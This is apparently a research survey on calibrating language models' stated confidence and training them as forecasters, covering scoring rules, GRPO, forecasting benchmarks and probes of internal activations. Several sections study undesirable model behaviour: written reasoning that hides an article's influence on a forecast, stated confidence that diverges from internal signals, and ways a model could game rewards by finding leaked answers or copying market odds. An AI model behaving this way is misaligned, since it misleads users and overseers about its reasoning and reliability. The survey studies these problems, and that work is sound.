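If a model already forecasts the true probability of 0.1, the odds of its forecast are 1/9, and its new target has odds of 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, a probability of about 0.012. As the forecasts fall, the target falls further. Forecasts end up at 0 for events with a chance below one half and at 1 for events with a chance above it. The log score gives the same formula, because its rewards for the two outcomes change in the same ratio as those of the Brier score. Rewarding Doubt would have had this problem too if it had used standard GRPO instead of PPO, since all its confidences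 for a question refer to one fixed answer.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the drift with a log-score reward. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a very simple model that could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Standard GRPO drove its forecasts to 0.01 in categories where the rate was below one half and to 0.99 where it was above. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

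They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biology experiments in which researchers disturb one gene in a cell and measure whether a chosen trait changes strongly.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide either. Accuracy, meaning how often a forecast is on the right side of 50%, is almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

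Ye and colleagues confirmed this on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it with and without the division, under both a Brier and a log reward. In both cases, the division made the Brier and log scores steadily worse during training and left accuracy about the same. Most of the decline was in reliability. The model's forecasts became too extreme, though the formula allows other errors when a question has more than two possible outcomes.

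Dropping the division can make the model's output less coherent. Turtel and colleagues found that modified GRPO sometimes produced sentence fragments or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. They added penalties for nonsense, text in the wrong language and missing explanations, which reduced these faults but did not remove them.

### Open-ended questions from the news

Yes-or-no questions test reasoning weakly, because a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) therefore introduces OpenForesight, a dataset of about 52,000 questions that require short free-form answers. One question asks who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. One language model generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second model filtered out most of them.

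More than 40% of the selected questions leaked their own answers, although the instructions forbade it. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. The 2026 conference version of the paper is titled *Curating the Future*.

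With open-ended questions, the model again chooses its own answer, so the form of the reward matters more. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The first depended only on accuracy and led to poor calibration. The second, which they call the Brier score, is the same as the RLCR reward. A model trained with it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. The third was the second plus another point for a right answer. It cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave higher accuracy with an equally good Brier score on the validation questions.

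The likely reason is that RLCR gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns only 0.0025 on average. "Unknown" earns 0, and the difference is hard to detect in noisy outcomes. With the extra point for a correct answer, the same attempt earns 0.0525 on average. The best confidence to state is still the true probability, because the extra point doesn't depend on confidence.

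The final model, OpenForecaster8B, received up to five news passages per question, all published at least a month before the question resolved. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than several other large models. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, although it had trained only on forecasts. Calibration learned from forecasting seems to carry over, at least partly, to questions about established facts.

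### Live questions

The surest way to keep an outcome out of a model's training data is to ask about the event before it happens. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that gives a model 500 yes-or-no questions at 20:00 every day. The questions should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it states a probability. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the negative Brier scores and updates the model with GRPO.

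Han and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then had the original and all eight daily versions of each model forecast the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while Brier scores and ECE fell, which is encouraging for such a short run. Over five monitored days, the system discarded about 36% of questions because their outcomes were not available at the scheduled time. At that rate, eight days would leave only about 2,600 usable questions.

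The discarded questions include ones about postponed events and results published late, so the remaining questions may not be typical. Waiting longer would reduce the number discarded but delay the reward. Han and colleagues also did not block prediction markets or betting sites, so a model could improve its Brier score by learning to find and copy the odds on live questions, without becoming a better forecaster.

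### Training the search for evidence

Turtel and colleagues supplied the evidence for each forecast, so their model learned only how to interpret it. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, also trains the model to search for articles, read them and run calculations. A proper score already rewards finding useful evidence. If an event looks 50% likely on the available evidence, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If one more article would show that the chance is either 90% or 10%, reading it improves the expected score to 0.09.

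AlphaBet's properness result splits the expected loss into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the loss from not finding everything in the dated news archive. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that differs from what the evidence found would justify. Under a strictly proper score, expected loss is lowest only when both gaps are zero. The result assumes that no information from after the forecast date leaks in, and it requires a version of GRPO that omits the division step.

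Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast most events on several dates as news accumulated, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. The reward for each forecast was its negative Brier score. The test events came from March to May 2026, after the training period. Many of these questions have more than two options, and the Brier score sums the squared errors over all options, so these scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are two collections of forecasting questions.

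| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained with Chandak and colleagues' method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

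Chandak and colleagues' method did poorly on Forecast-Dojo, probably because it trains a model on evidence the model didn't retrieve itself. When it had to search for itself, the trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

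To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles found by the untrained model and by AlphaBet, the trained one, and gave both sets to several models that could not search. Every model forecast better with AlphaBet's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. Most of the improvement was therefore in turning evidence into probabilities, though this comparison can't show whether those probabilities match the model's internal state.

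### When bad reasoning gets the right outcome

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, object that a correct forecast can come from good reasoning or a lucky guess, and the outcome doesn't show which. They examined 150 attempts by advanced models to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions and checked the errors by hand. Attempts with overstated evidence or a probability changed without a reason predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without detected errors.

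The finding is weaker evidence against proper scores than it looks. It compares how often forecasts favored the correct outcome, while the Brier score also penalizes forecasts that are right but underconfident and, much more heavily, those that are wrong and overconfident. Thirty questions is also a small sample. If flawed reasoning leads to worse probabilities, it scores worse on average over enough events, and if it doesn't, the outcomes give no reason to remove it. The objection is stronger on practical grounds, because a developer needs a great many outcomes and may have to wait weeks for each one.

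Chai and colleagues instead use a rubric, a list of criteria by which another language model grades the reasoning without knowing the outcome. The grader, GLM-5.2, judges the search, evidence, inferences, probabilities and the forecasting model's notes. Each stage earns a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. The reward is available immediately and shows which stage went wrong.

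But a rubric is not a proper scoring rule, because it grades whether a probability has a defensible basis. If the grader finds both 0.6 and 0.8 defensible, the reward does not favor the more accurate one. Chai and colleagues prove that rubric rewards reduce noise without changing the average direction of training. Their proof assumes that each grade equals the expected final reward at that point, which can be tested only against outcomes.

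Qwen3.6-35B was trained first on examples and then with the rubric. It had a tool for replacing its accumulated search results with a short summary of its current beliefs. The table shows Brier scores on 126 Polymarket questions from 31 August to 5 September 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | 0.221 |
| With the summary tool | 0.193 |
| After supervised training | 0.162 |
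| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.172 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 |
| Human reference | 0.134 |

Most of the improvement came before training with the rubric, which added 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. The table doesn't include a version of the model trained on outcomes, so it doesn't show that a rubric works better than a Brier reward.

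### Trained forecasters against markets and frontier models

In these 2026 tests, trained open models come close to frontier models or slightly beat them, but human crowds still forecast better. Chai and colleagues' best model clearly beat GPT-5.5. It also beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only by 0.006, which is too little to mean much on 126 questions. Both competitors also ran without the summary tool, which alone had improved Qwen's score by 0.028. AlphaBet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, but its average log score was 0.40 below the crowd's. That gap is equivalent to giving the actual outcome two thirds of the probability the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

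Mantic, a forecasting company, reports a similar result for frontier models in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. It trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using a Brier reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It found the Brier score more stable in training than the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, using a rescaled log score that gives 0 to a constant forecast of 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above every frontier model in the comparison.

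Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned about later events during training. This weakens the comparison with the frontier models, whose knowledge ended before the tournament began. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem.

Mantic says its system beat the human community's forecast in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, using off-the-shelf language models with no forecasting training and its own software for gathering evidence.

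## Does a forecaster say what its internal state indicates?

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the history questions used in training and on 40% of the chemistry questions. One bases its stated confidence on its internal uncertainty about each answer. The other has learned its success rate for each topic, so it states 90% on history and 40% on chemistry. If the first model's internal uncertainty is the same for every question within a topic, both models state the same numbers and earn the same reward.

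Users then ask about obscure history, where both models are right 30% of the time. The model that draws on its internal uncertainty can lower its confidence to 30%, but the one that learned topic averages still outputs 90%. The expected Brier score for an output of 90% on these questions is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, compared with 0.21 for an output of 30%.

The two models have the same expected score in training only if internal uncertainty carries no more information there than the topic does. Suppose internal uncertainty separates the history questions into two equal halves, one always answered correctly and the other answered correctly 80% of the time. Stating 100% on the first half and 80% on the second, instead of 90% on both, improves the expected Brier score on history from 0.09 to 0.08, so a strictly proper score favors the model that uses its internal state. This advantage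 is small, though, and noise in the training outcomes might hide it. A developer can increase it by including both easy and hard questions on each topic.

### A probe and a forecaster's stated confidence

Test scores on familiar questions can't distinguish these two models, so researchers have compared stated confidence with estimates taken from the activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), a forecasting model from Eternis. Eternis and Goodfire collaborated on the work, and Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback and review.

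EF-8B's overconfidence is not evidence that proper scoring rules fail, because the model apparently wasn't trained with one. Eternis trained it from Qwen3-8B on the OpenForesight questions, which Chandak and colleagues generated from news articles. Sarfati and colleagues call the method "RLVR-style" but don't give the reward, and plain RLVR would not reward EF-8B for stating honest confidence. The OpenForesight prompts do state a score of −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −1 − q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward minus 1, but the training code may not have used it. The conclusion of Sarfati and colleagues' paper also lists training with calibration-aware rewards as a next step, which suggests that EF-8B was not trained with them.

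Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on one EF-8B response to each of about 52,000 questions, labelled by whether the answer was right. They tried all 36 layers, seven positions in the response and three ways of combining activations across tokens. The version they chose uses layer 21 activations up to the end of the reasoning, before the final answer. It compresses each token's activations into two sets of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one set by every number in the other, and averages each product over the tokens. A weighted sum of these 4,096 averages gives the probability that the answer is right. The multiplications make this probe more flexible than a linear one. They trained it with the log loss, which is strictly proper, and left EF-8B unchanged.

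On 302 test questions with ten responses each, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Answers given about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given about 75% were right 44%. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because Sarfati and colleagues seem to have picked its layer and position using scores on the same test questions.

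They conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The equal AUROCs allow a simpler explanation, which is that EF-8B's stated confidence already ranks its answers as well as the probe does and its main fault is scale. As with Qwen-2.5-3B after Rewarding Doubt, a developer could correct much of that fault by relabelling the confidence levels, without looking at activations. The probe and the stated confidence might still identify different errors, which could be tested by combining them and checking whether AUROC rises.

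Much of the probe's information seems to concern the question rather than the particular answer. Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. In EF-32B, a larger model in the same family, confidence stated after reasoning and confidence stated when forced to answer without it had a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. This information could reflect which questions the model itself can answer, or how difficult the questions are in general, as the topic averages do.

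EF-8B was right 86–94% of the time when a news article in its prompt contained the correct answer, and only 26–33% of the time otherwise. A model could therefore get a good score by stating high confidence whenever an article seems to name an answer, but this shortcut would fail where the articles are missing or misleading.

Sarfati and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Going from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the share of responses that gave the most common answer from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also held steady at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, so the steady confidence up to that point doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to notice that its responses disagreed more. Average confidence was about 13 points too high in that range.

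### New sources and altered evidence

The two kinds of model from the opening example should behave differently on unfamiliar questions. Sarfati and colleagues used questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, which differ from the training questions in theme and format.

| Questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
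| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

On Al Jazeera, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587, not far above chance. This could happen because the model had learned which kinds of training question it usually gets right, or because its internal uncertainty had become less informative. RLCR's uneven calibration off-distribution could have either explanation. The prompts for the Sky Sports set and one of the two Al Jazeera sets also lacked news articles, so a confidence rule based on the articles would have had little information to use.

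The probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence on both new sources, but its ECE roughly tripled on Al Jazeera. If the activations contain an uncertainty signal that means the same thing on unfamiliar questions, this probe did not read it reliably. Sarfati and colleagues do not report the probe's AUROC on these questions, so its lower ECE could come from a better overall level of confidence rather than better discrimination.

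They also changed the evidence in the prompt and tracked the stated probability, the probe's estimate and the written reasoning. In one test, they removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of them, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary repeated samples.

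Some of the 107 cases may be noise. Each stated probability was an average over three responses. If single responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a shift of 0.05 could easily happen by chance.

In the other test, the researchers inserted a misleading article written by another language model. EF-8B adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12. The model usually disclosed the false evidence it used but failed to recognize that it was unreliable, which fits the idea that its forecasts depend heavily on the content of the articles it is given.

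Across both tests, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. Only the written explanation left out the article's influence in these cases, so Sarfati and colleagues' name for the probe, a "lie detector", fits the explanation better than the stated number. The stated number is therefore related to the information that the probe reads, but the correlation doesn't show that this information produces the number, because the changed prompt could affect each separately.

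### Confidence as willingness to commit

A model's stated confidence might also reflect something internal other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Think. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain with "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the stated confidence predicted correctness with how well it predicted the later choice.

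Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher for committing, averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. For the four models tested without written reasoning, Kumaran made the same comparison using the probability the model gave to its chosen answer letter, and the average difference was only 0.015. This probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

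The 0.16 difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about anything except correctness. The calibrated model described earlier states 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest. If it commits whenever it states 90%, its confidence predicts committing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74. The difference is 0.26, as large as any Kumaran found for confidence on a labelled scale in the models without written reasoning, even though this model's confidence is honest.

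Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness by removing the part of it that a linear fit on the answer probability could predict. If it were only a noisy estimate, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. The remainder still predicted the choice to commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. So stated confidence seems to contain a component related to the model's later behaviour and not to whether it is right. The test assumes that the answer probability captures most of the evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for these four models but not for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probability did in four of seven comparisons.

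The activations of Gemma 4 gave similar results. Kumaran trained linear probes on them right after the model had answered, before any mention of committing or abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but another, trained to predict correctness, reached only about 0.66. That is about as good as combining the model's stated confidences with its answer probability, so this probe did not reveal better knowledge about correctness in the activations. Kumaran also shifted the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, which changed how often Gemma 4 abstained.

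These results make it harder to answer the question about internal uncertainty with a yes or no. A model's stated confidence can reflect an internal state that affects its behaviour, even if that state is a poor guide to whether the model is right. For example, a model that is committed to a wrong answer and states high confidence in it would report its commitment accurately but give a bad probability.

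Kumaran used existing models and did not train them for calibration. Training with a proper scoring rule should reduce the component he found, because anything in stated confidence that is unrelated to correctness lowers the reward. Repeating his experiment on one model before and after this training would show how much of the component remains.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

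A probe can also pick up information that seems relevant to correctness but does not predict it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They made the result of an earlier step wrong, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. They then checked whether the activations encoded the error, whether the model's final answer was wrong, and what confidence the model stated.

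A linear probe separated contexts with an error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Among the contexts with an error, however, the probe was near chance at predicting which would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem the model could otherwise solve. Some models recover from these errors, and the probe's reading did not show when they would. A reading that stayed high over several steps was not a better sign of failure than a brief peak, contrary to what Goel and colleagues had predicted before running the experiment.

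The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 but used only two values, and the error rate was about the same at each. Goel and colleagues call this "knowing but not saying". The phrase fits the error in the context, which the probe could detect but the stated confidence did not reflect. It doesn't fit the final answer, because the probe could barely predict whether that would be wrong, and a calibrated model can't be expected to state what its activations don't indicate.

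Even the word "knowing" slightly overstates the result, because the corrupted and clean contexts contain different numbers, and a probe might learn what the wrong numbers tend to look like. Goel and colleagues tested this by leaving one kind of error out of the probe's training and then checking the probe on it. The probe still worked, so it had learned something more general than the appearance of each kind of error. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and received no further training, so this experiment also doesn't show what calibration training would change.

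### Is the probe only a better-fitted predictor?

A probe may have a lower ECE than a model's stated confidence only because the probe was trained to predict correctness. Researchers train it with a proper loss on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the language model has usually had no such training for the number it writes. The gap may then show only that fitting a predictor to outcomes works, which the experiments with Rewarding Doubt and RLCR had already shown. It need not mean that the model has a better internal estimate than the one it states.

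Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared linear probes with stated confidence in five open instruction-tuned models. After the models had answered, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.06 on mathematics and 0.18 on logic. But Kale trained each probe on 60% of the questions in a dataset and tested it on the rest, so the probe was fitted to the success rate for that kind of question and the stated confidence was not.

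AUROC is a harder test because it ignores the scale. If a probe ranks answers better than the stated confidence does, it must be using information that the stated number lacks. Sarfati and colleagues found this in three other models, one of which is known to have had calibration training. They trained that model themselves by applying Ma and colleagues' DCPO method to Qwen3-8B, and tested it on problems from two mathematics contests.

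| Model and questions | Calibration training | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, forecasting | Reward not given | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | None in the study | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | None in the study | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B with DCPO, mathematics | Yes | 0.93 | at most 0.87 | 0.143 | 0.125 after recalibration |

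In the GLM models, part of the probe's advantage may come from detecting answers or probabilities that the model had already drafted in its reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues removed responses containing these drafts, the AUROC advantage was still 0.11 on GLM-4.5-Air. On GLM-4.7-Flash it fell to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The DCPO model is the most relevant case because its stated confidence remained less informative than its activations even after training meant to fix this. But it is weak evidence against proper scoring rules, since DCPO's confidence reward is not one. The 0.93 may also partly reflect the mix of problems. One of the contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder than the other, so a probe could score well above chance just by recognizing which contest a problem came from. In that case, the probe would also be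 using the topic-average rule.

The probe's better ranking rules out a mere error of scale, but the probe may still be judging the text rather than the model's own uncertainty, much as Li and colleagues' Llama model learned to judge GPT-4o's answers. A useful control would be to give the same questions and responses to a different model of similar ability and train a probe on its activations. If the second probe did equally well, the first would be no evidence of self-knowledge. If it did worse, the answering model's activations would contain information about its own chance of success that the text does not reveal.

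A developer could use this internal signal whether or not it amounts to a belief. Sarfati and colleagues suggest training a model to state the probe's estimate. They add that this training might improve or degrade the signal, and that nobody should assume either without testing.

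## Training stated confidence on the model's internal signals

Sarfati and colleagues only suggested training a model to state a probe's estimate. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B this way. Both are open models that write out their reasoning before answering. The trained models are much better calibrated, but it is less clear whether their stated confidence reflects their own uncertainty, because the probe itself learned from answers marked right or wrong.

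### Overwriting the stated number

Xi and colleagues fitted a linear probe on responses to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It uses the activations after the reasoning, just before the answer begins, to predict whether the answer will be right. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions not used to fit the probe, the probe's ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for Qwen's stated confidence.

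Most users can't read a model's activations, so Xi and colleagues use the probe only to prepare training data, in a method they call probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD). The model writes 20 responses to each training question, and the probe scores each one. A program then replaces every confidence stated in the response, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, Qwen answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

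Another language model filters out responses whose wording no longer fits the stated confidence, such as "definitely true" beside 35. The base checkpoint, which is the same model before instruction and reasoning training, is then trained to imitate 10,000 of the edited responses. A variant, Probe-SD-Q, labels every response to a question with the probe's average score for that question.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The off-distribution columns average EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions people typed into Google) and a checked subset of SimpleQA.

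| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Off-distribution ECE | Off-distribution AUROC | Off-distribution Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Trained on the share of samples that agreed | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
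| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

On Ministral, off-distribution ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with Probe-SD and to 0.089 with Probe-SD-Q. When Xi and colleagues ran the same training on Qwen without overwriting the stated confidence numbers, off-distribution ECE stayed at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers.

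Training directly on outcomes worked about as well as Probe-SD. ConfTuner, which uses a Brier loss and no probe, had slightly worse calibration than Probe-SD off-distribution but better discrimination and a better Brier score, though Xi and colleagues ran it only once. Probe-SD has a clearer advantage in keeping the final confidence consistent with the reasoning. About 22% of ConfTuner's responses mention a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differs from it by more than 20 points. In one response, the reasoning gives a confidence of "maybe around 60%", but the final number is 20. With Probe-SD, gaps this large appeared in 0.1% of the responses that mention a confidence in the reasoning.

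Xi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest run (437 steps), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They did little tuning, so this is weak evidence against RLCR, but Damani and colleagues also had limited success with a Qwen3 model. Training may have had little effect because reinforcement learning can only make a model state more often the confidence levels it already samples, and this model seldom stated low ones. To address this, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses CalibSFT to reshape the model's confidence before reinforcement learning.

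### What the new labels teach

The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948 over all of Qwen's responses, but only 0.743 when ranking right and wrong responses to the same question. Picking the response with the highest probe score out of 32 was 77.8% accurate, barely above the 77.1% from a majority vote, although at least one response was right on 87.9% of the questions. This may be why Probe-SD-Q loses nothing by ignoring differences between responses to the same question.

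The ability to rank answers by confidence transferred to mathematics. Qwen trained with Probe-SD on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.872 on MATH-500, against 0.718 after the same training without overwritten numbers. The probe ranked answers similarly well, but its ECE was 0.398. The original model solved 94% of the problems, so most of that error must be underconfidence. The trained model had an ECE of 0.053, though a low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration when nearly every answer is right.

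Xi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and presented each test question with its options in four orders. ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023, and from 0.127 to 0.058 on the harder MMLU-Pro. But the models stayed overconfident in firm misconceptions. On questions where a model preferred the same wrong option in every order, it was right only about 5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.89 before training and 0.69 after Probe-SD, close to the probe's own average of 0.67.

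If a model answers a question ten times, the share of right answers estimates its accuracy on that question better than the probe does, with a typical error of 0.08 against 0.19. Yet training on these shares produced a worse-calibrated model than training on the probe's estimates. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made hybrid labels that took the ranking of responses from one source and the spread of values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and the shares' spread gave an off-distribution ECE of 0.145, compared with 0.233 for the reverse. Most of the benefit of the probe's ranking came from questions the model almost never got right.

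Their explanation is that the probe's scores depend only on information in the activations, so a model can learn the rule behind them and apply it to new questions. Accuracy shares also vary for reasons the activations don't encode, and a model can only memorize that variation. The correlations on training questions support this: Qwen's stated confidence correlated 0.92 with the probe's labels after Probe-SD, but only 0.86 with the accuracy shares after training on those shares. But a rule based on how obscure a question's subject is would also be easy to learn, and it would carry little information about the model's state on a particular answer. The explanation also assumes that the base checkpoint represents questions in much the same way as the later version used to train the probe.

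### Steering the number while the model writes it

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) changed activations during generation instead of training the model. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to solve a problem, to state only how confident they were that they could solve it, or to do both.

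Miao and Ungar fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model solved each problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", because the activations contain information about accuracy but the model bases its stated confidence on something else.

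The near-zero similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence for this claim than it seems. If a model's stated confidence hardly tracks its accuracy, the directions that best predict each should differ, so the low similarity partly restates the poor calibration. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also have near-zero similarity. A stronger test compared sets of ten directions. Removing the ten that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power, so information about accuracy and information about stated confidence do seem largely separate in this model.

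The result also depends on how the directions are computed. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations, the similarity reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt but fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the prompt or from preparation to solve the problem.

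To steer confidence, the researchers asked each question under 11 versions of the confidence prompt, some urging caution and others urging trust in the model's reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations when it stated low confidence from its average activations when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over all questions. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector moved Llama's average confidence on the MATH problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. The vector also worked on other datasets, but its effect was weak in Qwen, where confidence on MMLU ranged only from 58% to 69%.

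The full method uses the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model. For each problem, the probe predicts the model's chance of success, and a curve fitted on other problems gives the steering strength that should make its stated confidence match that prediction. The model then states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and the average is the final estimate.

| Model on MATH | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
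|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These figures compare average confidence with each problem's success rate over 50 attempts, so they aren't comparable with ECEs based on single answers. The steered number is calibrated because the probe is. The experiment shows that a developer can make the model write the probe's estimate, which is a weaker result than showing that the model draws on its own uncertainty. Showing users the probe's estimate directly would take much less computation, but Miao and Ungar don't report how well that would work.

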